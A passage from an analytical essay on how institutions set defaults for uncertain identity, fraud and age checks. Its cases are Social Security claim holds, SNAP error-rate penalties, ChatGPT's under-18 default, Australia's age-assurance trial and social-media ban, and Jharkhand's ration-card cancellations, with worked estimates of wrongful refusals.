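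Less than a month later, the Social Security Administration's internal memo *Strengthening Identity Assurance* (2025) reported that the hold had reduced field offices' ability to process telephone retirement claims on time by 25 percent. The memo also said the software had found no case with a high probability of fraud. Other internal documents, described in Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025), reported two such cases among more than 110,000 claims. The software had flagged fewer than 1 percent of claims as potentially fraudulent.

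At a rate of two likely frauds per 110,000 claims, the agency would have to hold 55,000 claims to catch one. If a three-day hold costs the average claimant just $5, the holds are worthwhile only if that fraud would have cost more than $275,000. Some people apply months before their first payment is due and would lose nothing from a hold, but more than 140,000 retirement claims had already been waiting for over 60 days.

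The low yield could also mean that the software missed most of the fraud, or that thieves heard about the check and stayed away. Neither possibility would by itself justify holding claims for three days. The delay wouldn't help the software find the fraud it misses, and the agency could deter thieves by checking claims after approving them.

The memo recommended roughly that. The agency would approve claims without the hold, keep running the software, and send suspicious cases to a special unit. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reports that the agency dropped the hold in mid-May, about five weeks after it began.

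The case for delay is stronger when somebody calls to change the bank account that receives a benefit, because a thief who succeeds can divert payments from a pensioner who depends on them. The agency told Nextgov/FCW that new checks on such changes had flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers in a month and saved an estimated $19.9 million. Its evidence was again partly that many people did not try again after being flagged. It said this was true of up to 72 percent of them, and called it a "strong indicator" that many attempts were not legitimate. Some of these people may have been pensioners who could not get a code online and lived too far from an office. The other 28 percent, at least 5,600 people, did try again, and many were presumably genuine.

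The agency reversed its policy much faster than Michigan did, possibly because the hold created work for the agency's staff, while Michigan's system saved work and brought in penalties. But the press had also obtained the agency's documents, and the hold was much easier to remove than a computer system.

### What a shopper and a claimant can do next

A shopper whose card is declined can usually try another card, pay in cash or call her bank. Some banks text her to ask whether the payment is hers, so she can approve it and try again within a minute. If her bank refuses too many payments, she can switch banks, which gives the bank a reason to limit its mistakes.

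An unemployed worker cannot take her claim to a competitor. When California suspended payments in December 2020, a claimant had to photograph or film herself so that ID.me's software could compare her face with her documents. If the software did not recognise her, she needed help from a person while her rent was still due, but LAist reports that fewer than 1 percent of callers to the state's call centres during the pandemic reached a member of staff.

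The claimant has stronger formal rights, because she can appeal to a separate board. The California State Auditor's *State High-Risk Audit Program* (2025) found that in 2023 and 2024 the board changed the decision in the claimant's favour on more than 43 percent of the issues claimants appealed. But as of March 2025, the board resolved fewer than 4 percent of first appeals within 30 days, while the federal standard is at least 60 percent. A claimant with a good chance of winning could therefore expect to go more than a month without the money. These figures cover all kinds of eligibility decisions, not only suspected fraud, and people with weak cases may be less likely to appeal.

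The most important factor is whether the person has another source of money that day. A shopper with one bank account and no cash is in much the same position as the claimant if her bank freezes the account, and she has no appeals board. A retired worker with savings may barely notice a three-day delay. An institution could often ask the person whether she has other money, or estimate it from its own records.

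Stopping fraud also helps claimants. When a thief claims in somebody else's name, the victim may receive a tax bill for benefits she never got, or be unable to claim when she loses her own job. The California State Auditor warned in 2021 that complaints of identity theft had already overwhelmed the department. Failing open can block a legitimate claimant later, and nobody can tell her why until the department has sorted out the two claims.

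### How to tell whether liability changes the default

These cases fit the idea that institutions guard against the error they pay for, but none of them proves it. The best test would be to change who pays for errors at one of two similar institutions and see whether only that one changes its settings.

Suppose researchers follow 10,000 payments a month with a 5 percent fraud score. Before a new refund rule, banks decline 20 percent of them. Afterwards, banks covered by the rule decline 60 percent, while similar banks elsewhere still decline 20 percent. If the scores are equally accurate throughout, liability is the likely cause. If both groups rise to 60 percent, a wave of fraud is a better explanation. Researchers could also look at the written limits that banks give card networks for stand-in processing, which show directly what each bank has chosen for an outage.

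The EU's payment reform offers a test of how liability affects fraud screening. It will make banks pay for more of the fraud they miss without making them pay more for legitimate payments they refuse, so one would expect them to refuse more doubtful transfers. The new rules on checking payees' names will apply six months later than the rest, which may help researchers separate the effects of the two sets of rules.

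A change to food aid in the United States may provide evidence sooner. Until recently, the federal government paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, which help low-income families buy food, and the states decided who received them. From October 2027, a state's share of the cost will depend on its payment error rate:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
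| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

California's error rate was nearly 11 percent in 2024, which would cost the state about $1.8 billion a year. Reducing the rate to just below 10 percent would save it about $600 million. For the first year, states can choose to use their error rate from 2025 or 2026, so they already have a reason to lower it.

The rate counts both overpayments and underpayments, so a state cannot improve it by paying every family less. But it covers only families who receive benefits, and the federal government measures wrongful refusals separately. A state could therefore lower its bill by demanding more documents from families whose income is hard to verify and turning away those who cannot supply them. Researchers could test for this by comparing wrongful refusals in states with error rates just above and just below 6, 8 and 10 percent,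 before and after the change. If refusals rise mainly in states that would save money by crossing one of these thresholds, that would be good evidence that liability affects the default.

A state could also test the opposite change by paying claimants for wrongful suspensions. At $20 a day, a three-week suspension of 600,000 legitimate claims would cost $252 million. A department facing that bill might write to people before stopping their money, or suspend only the claims with the highest scores. If it still suspended as many people, the suspensions would probably have another cause, such as a staff shortage or fear of headlines about fraud.

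## Age and identity checks, and whether wrongful refusals are noticed

A state can compensate people it wrongly cut off only if it knows who they are. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for refusing relies on those people to complain. After an age or identity check, many of them cannot easily complain, for instance because they have no document to prove their case.

### ChatGPT's default for users of uncertain age

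In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would estimate whether each ChatGPT user was an adult. If it was not confident or had incomplete information, it would "default to the under-18 experience" and give adults ways to prove their age (*Building towards age prediction*, 2025). The rollout began in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it.

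The default fails closed but still provides a reduced service. A user in the under-18 experience keeps the account and can still ask questions, but ChatGPT limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, depictions of self-harm and some other material. Most adults would lose little, though a novelist writing a murder scene would lose more.

If a new prediction moves an adult's account into the under-18 experience, OpenAI sends an email and shows a prompt in ChatGPT. Users can then prove their age with a live selfie or an identity document through Persona, the company whose service failed during the Google Cloud outage. In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly placed users would "always have a fast, simple way" to do this. Its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, is less definite. Anyone whose account has moved can verify at any time, but other users have to check whether they have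 the option. A fault in the mobile apps showed the option to some users who did not have it.

On the help page, OpenAI also promises the email and prompt only for accounts that move. An adult who starts out in the under-18 experience may never learn why ChatGPT avoids a subject, and may assume everyone gets the same cautious answer.

The default has not kept all minors out of the adult version. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* both cite a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system had at times classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people. The error mattered more because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic chats, which it postponed indefinitely in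 March 2026.

The default for doubtful cases doesn't apply to a 16-year-old whom the age model confidently takes for an adult, perhaps because he has had his account for years and asks about tax. Similarly, a new kind of scam doesn't trigger the default if a fraud model scores it at nearly zero. OpenAI could require more confidence before treating anyone as an adult, but that would also move more adults into the under-18 experience.

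Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors. If the system misses 12 of them and wrongly places 5 percent of the adults in the under-18 experience, that experience contains 88 minors and 45 adults. If a stricter setting misses only 6 minors but wrongly places 15 percent of the adults there, it contains 94 minors and 135 adults. The press reports include no figure for adults wrongly treated as minors, so we can't tell which example is closer to the truth.

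The 1975 argument is right about who will complain. A teenager with adult access has no reason to report it, while an adult with restricted access does. But OpenAI learns of its mistake only if the adult proves her age. She may not want to send an image of her face to Persona, a company she has never heard of, even though it deletes the image within seven days. The number of adults who verify their age is therefore a minimum for the number wrongly restricted, as the number of successful appeals was for YouTube's wrongful removals.

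### What the Australian trial measured

Testing people whose ages are known avoids this problem, because it also counts people who are wrongly refused but would never complain. The Australian government commissioned such tests before its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect. The main report, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025), covers 48 providers of age checks and parental controls. The trial tested whether the technology works in general, and did not rank products or recommend a policy.

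Some of the products estimate age from a photograph of a face. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) describes about 28,000 tests on these photographs, mostly of school pupils and the rest of "mystery shoppers". The table shows how often the systems made the wrong decision at two age limits.

| True age | Limit of 13 | Limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% wrongly admitted | 25% wrongly admitted (all under 13) |
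| 13 | 24% wrongly refused | 38% wrongly admitted |
| 14 | 10% wrongly refused | 59% wrongly admitted |
| 15 | 6% wrongly refused | 73% wrongly admitted |
| 16 | 1% wrongly refused | 14% wrongly refused |
| 17 | 1% wrongly refused | 9% wrongly refused |
| 18 | less than 1% wrongly refused | 2% wrongly refused |

The report's text and table give different rates of wrongful refusal. For the lower age limit, the text gives 22 percent for 13-year-olds, falling to 6 percent at age 15, while the table gives 24 percent for 13-year-olds. For the higher limit of 16, the text gives 8.5 percent for 16-year-olds and 2.6 percent for 17-year-olds. These nearly match the table's figures for people a year older, so somebody may have misread a column. The results for the higher limit also leave out two providers that performed badly throughout, which makes the technology look better than it was.

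According to the trial, errors are negligible outside an uncertain band of two to three years on either side of an age limit. That is roughly right for people above the limit but, at least in these results, wrong for younger children. Systems with a limit of 13 admitted 47 percent of 11-year-olds and 63 percent of 12-year-olds, according to the report's own table, although the report says they reliably reject both ages. At both limits, the systems wrongly admitted far more people just below the line than they wrongly refused just above it. A platform that used them without a safety margin would mostly fail open.

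### How a safety margin moves the burden

A platform with a minimum age of 16 can reduce wrongful admissions by requiring an estimated age of, say, 19. The trial recommends margins like this, but one of its reasons is mistaken. It found that the systems correctly admitted more than 95 percent of people only when they were about 19 or older, and concluded that platforms should require an estimated age of 19 to be reliable. Raising the required age keeps out more 15-year-olds, but it also refuses more 16-year-olds, whom the systems were already refusing too often.

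If the estimates for each age follow a bell curve with the spread that the trial measured, a bar of 19 would admit roughly 34 percent of 15-year-olds instead of 73 percent. But it would refuse roughly 48 percent of 16-year-olds, 41 percent of 17-year-olds and 20 percent of 18-year-olds, all of whom are old enough to have an account.

The platform can soften this by offering a second method of proof. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part F* (2025) describes a sequence that starts with information such as the age of an email address, then uses a face scan if the result is unclear, and ends with an identity document. Suppose that one in five 16-year-olds has no document the platform accepts, and that everyone else who fails the face scan supplies one.

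| Rule | 15-year-olds wrongly admitted, per 1,000 | 16-year-olds asked for a document, per 1,000 | 16-year-olds wrongly refused, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated age of 16, no second method | 733 | 0 | 139 |
| Estimated age of 19, no second method | about 340 | 0 | about 480 |
| Estimated age of 19, then a document | about 340 | about 480 | about 96 |

With the second method, the platform makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than it did at the start, but almost half of the 16-year-olds have to hand over a document. The original 139 were refused because they looked young, and some could have passed on another day in better light. The 96 whom the platform still refuses lack papers, so a better photograph will not help them.

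How many people end up in this position depends largely on how many give up between the face scan and the document, which the trial did not measure. Its staff assessed sequences of checks through documentation and interviews with providers, and nobody tested a whole sequence in use. Eight providers demonstrated that they could offer a second method, but that does not show who manages to use it.

The burden may also fall unevenly between groups. The trial's main report found that differences between racial groups stayed within recognised tolerances, but the volume on age estimation recorded more wrongful admissions among people with darker skin. It also noted that the systems' developers had too few images of Indigenous people to train on. A dark-skinned 14-year-old may therefore get less protection from the age limit than a lighter-skinned classmate, and neither she nor the platform would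 have any reason to notice.

### After Australia's under-16 rule took effect

Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. They had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by early March, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. One child can have several accounts, some of them unused, so these totals do not show how many children left.

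EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports on a survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15 in March and April 2026. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform had fallen from 52.4 to 42.1 percent since the rule began. The share who had used such a platform, with or without an account, had fallen only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent.

More than half of the children who kept an account said that nobody had asked them to prove their age, according to Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids*. *More than 80% of kids still using social media despite ban* (Given) adds that 37 percent had listed their age as 16 or over. Only 18 percent said that a platform had wrongly estimated them to be above the limit, so inaccurate face scans were not the main reason children kept their accounts. *Australia's under-16 social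 media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, July 2026) describes a test in which people who had helped design the country's age-check regime opened 50 accounts with a stated age of 16. Nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof.

Most platforms fail open at sign-up. They accept the age a user gives and rely on software to flag accounts that seem to belong to a child. On some platforms, this flagging takes months.

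Where platforms did check, some let users try again many times. eSafety found that certain platforms allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although the companies that supply the technology generally advise no more than five. In the trial, a 13-year-old had a 38 percent chance of passing a limit of 16. If each attempt were independent, five attempts would raise that to 91 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.38)⁵ ≈ 0.91

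The true figure is probably lower, because a child who looks young in one photograph tends to look young in the next. A second try also helps people who are wrongly refused. On the same assumption, it would cut the share of 16-year-olds refused from 14 to 2 percent. eSafety's solution is to demand a different and stronger proof, such as a bank record or identity document, once a platform has reason to suspect a user is too young.

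At least one platform let children in while trying to avoid wrongful refusals. Before the rule took effect, the platform told users who had given an age under 16 that they could take an age check if that age was wrong. eSafety thinks that many children predictably tried the check, and that a face scan would have passed a good number of the 14- and 15-year-olds.

#### Which mistakes the regulator could see

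According to eSafety, refusals of people aged 16 or over do not appear to be a widespread problem. This may well be right, since platforms that seldom ask for proof of age have few chances to refuse someone wrongly. But the evidence eSafety cites is that it received only some submissions about these refusals from the public. It received just over 760 submissions in total through its form in three months, mostly about children who still had accounts. Its surveys covered children under 16 and their parents, so they could not include a 17-year-old who had lost her account.

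The penalties are just as one-sided. eSafety's guidance asks platforms to avoid blocking people who are old enough, but a platform that fails to take reasonable steps to keep children out can be fined up to A$49.5 million. If platforms add a safety margin because of that threat, they will refuse more 16- and 17-year-olds, and the regulator will still rely on those teenagers to find its form.

The errors that people do report are wrongful admissions, which Saltzer and Schroeder expected to stay hidden. Parents in Australia can see that a 13-year-old still has an account, and many have told the platform. The platforms often did not act on these reports. Some demanded proof that the person reporting was the child's parent, such as a lawyer's letter. Others had a moderator look through the account and left it open if nothing in it revealed the child's age.

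Parents may be getting worse at noticing when their children use social media. The proportion who did not know their child had used it reportedly rose by 10 percent after the ban began. A child whose parents believe the ban has worked may be less inclined to tell them about a threatening message.

### When a failed check costs a family its food

The stakes are higher in India's Public Distribution System, which provides subsidised grain through local shops to households with a ration card. Officials wanted to stop "leakage", meaning grain that the government pays for but no entitled household receives. In the eastern state of Jharkhand, they began to require proof of identity through Aadhaar, a national identity number linked to fingerprints and other biometric data. Matching a fingerprint is much simpler than judging a post or guessing an age, but it can also fail for someone entitled to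 the grain.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied the reforms using a large randomised experiment and comparisons over time. Randomly chosen areas introduced the fingerprint requirement first, and the researchers compared them with otherwise similar areas that had not yet introduced it. The requirement by itself did not noticeably reduce leakage, but it cut the rations of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number by roughly a tenth on average.

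Leakage fell later, when the state began using the shops' electronic sales records to decide how much grain to send them, but families also received less. If a shopkeeper had already sold his surplus illegally, a smaller delivery left his customers short. Over the whole reform, corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point.

The state also declared that all ration cards without a linked Aadhaar number would become void on 5 April 2017, and it described most of the cancelled cards as fake. Scroll.in's *Jharkhand* reports that the government first said it had cancelled 1.1 million cards for this reason and later said 696,000. The government evidently had trouble counting the cancellations, let alone identifying which ones were wrong.

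Muralidharan and colleagues examined ten randomly selected districts, where the state had deleted 144,000 cards it called fake between 2016 and 2018. Almost 90 percent of the cards, close to 130,000, belonged to real households. Some of these households may have lost their cards for good reason, such as having moved away or holding two.

Under the threshold formula, cancelling a card that has a 10 percent chance of being fake makes sense only if leaving a fake card active does more than nine times as much harm as cancelling a real one. That seems unlikely, because the government loses only some grain each month to a fake card, while cancelling a real one can leave a family hungry.

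Jharkhand treated a missing Aadhaar number as evidence that a household did not exist, the same mistake Michigan made when it treated an unanswered letter as evidence of fraud. The number might also have been missing because nobody had told the family about the deadline, or because a clerk had typed it wrongly.

Exceptions can reduce the damage, but each kind helps only some people. Aadhaar can also confirm identity with a code sent to a registered mobile phone. This helps a labourer whose fingerprints have worn away, provided he has a phone and the number on file is current, but not a family whose card the state has already cancelled. In a separate review of biometric checks in Indian welfare programmes, Muralidharan and colleagues made five suggestions, the first of which was to build in safeguards.

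Under a reduced service, the shop could have kept selling all these families their ration for three months and recorded each sale as unverified, which would have given officials time to visit. If a month's ration is worth $10, three months of grain on 14,000 fake cards would have cost $420,000, and the 130,000 real households would have kept receiving their rations.

### Who could complain, and to whom

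The people refused in these cases had very different chances of putting things right.

| Who is wrongly refused | How she is likely to find out | What she can do | What she lacks in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult using ChatGPT | An email and a prompt, if a new prediction moved her account | Send a selfie or identity document | Some kinds of content |
| A 16-year-old on a social media platform | The platform refuses or closes her account | Try again, show a document if she has one, or write to the regulator | Her account and her contacts there |
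| A family in Jharkhand | The shop refuses to sell them grain | Ask the shopkeeper or a local official | Part of their food |

Complaining is easiest for the people with the least at stake. The ChatGPT user can fix the problem in a few minutes without leaving home. A mother in Jharkhand may have to give up a day's wages to see an official, just when she needs the money to buy grain at full price.

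She may also have to complain to someone who gains from the refusal. If a shopkeeper says the machine did not recognise her fingerprint, she cannot easily tell whether he is lying so that he can sell her ration himself. Similarly, visitors who were blocked because of Cloudflare's false bot scores could complain only to the website that was blocking them.

The family knows at once that it has no grain, but the office that cancelled its card may never hear of the error. Saltzer and Schroeder were therefore right in only one sense that such errors come to light quickly. An institution that judges its accuracy by the number of complaints will also look more accurate if it makes complaining harder.

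### What an institution would have to record

An institution that wants to know how often it wrongly refuses people has to track what happens after each refusal. It should record whether the check was unsure, offline or confident, and whether the person then tried again, passed by another method, appealed or never returned. It should also record how long the person waited, because otherwise someone who proves their age after two minutes would look the same in the records as someone who does so after a month.

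An institution should separately record people who drop out of an age or identity check, rather than counting them as fraudulent or under age. It can then follow up a random sample to estimate what share of them were legitimate.

Suppose that a platform refuses 10,000 people in a month. 3,000 of them appeal by trying a second method of proving their age, and 2,700 pass. The other 7,000 leave. Staff choose 500 of those 7,000 at random, offer them help on a video call and reach 400, of whom 160 turn out to be old enough. The share of the 500 who were old enough is therefore between 32 percent, if none of the 100 people staff could not reach were old enough, and 52 percent, if all of them were. Applied to everyone who left, that is between about 2,200 and 3,600 wrongful refusals, before allowing for sampling error. With the 2,700 who passed on appeal, the total is between about 4,900 and 6,300,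 around twice as many as the appeals process revealed.

The records create a privacy risk, especially for identity checks. The Australian trial criticised some providers for building tools, before anyone had asked for them, that would let regulators or the police retrace how a person had proved their age. To find wrongful refusals, a platform needs only the outcome of each attempt and a way to contact the people sampled, not their selfies or passports. It can delete the contact details once the follow-up is over.

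An institution can't follow up with people it refused if they left no contact details, as when a website turns away a new visitor. It can instead recruit volunteers whose ages it already knows and ask them to sign up as any new user would. If 60 of 1,000 volunteers aged 16 and 17 fail to get an account, the rate of wrongful refusal is about 6 percent, whether or not any of them would have complained. eSafety could also include 16- and 17-year-olds in its survey of children and ask whether a platform has locked them out.

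For ration cards, checking is most useful before the refusal takes effect. Officials in Jharkhand could have randomly chosen 400 of the cards they planned to cancel and visited the addresses. If they had found real families at 360 of them, they could have estimated that 90 percent of the cards were not fake, give or take about three percentage points, before any family lost its grain.
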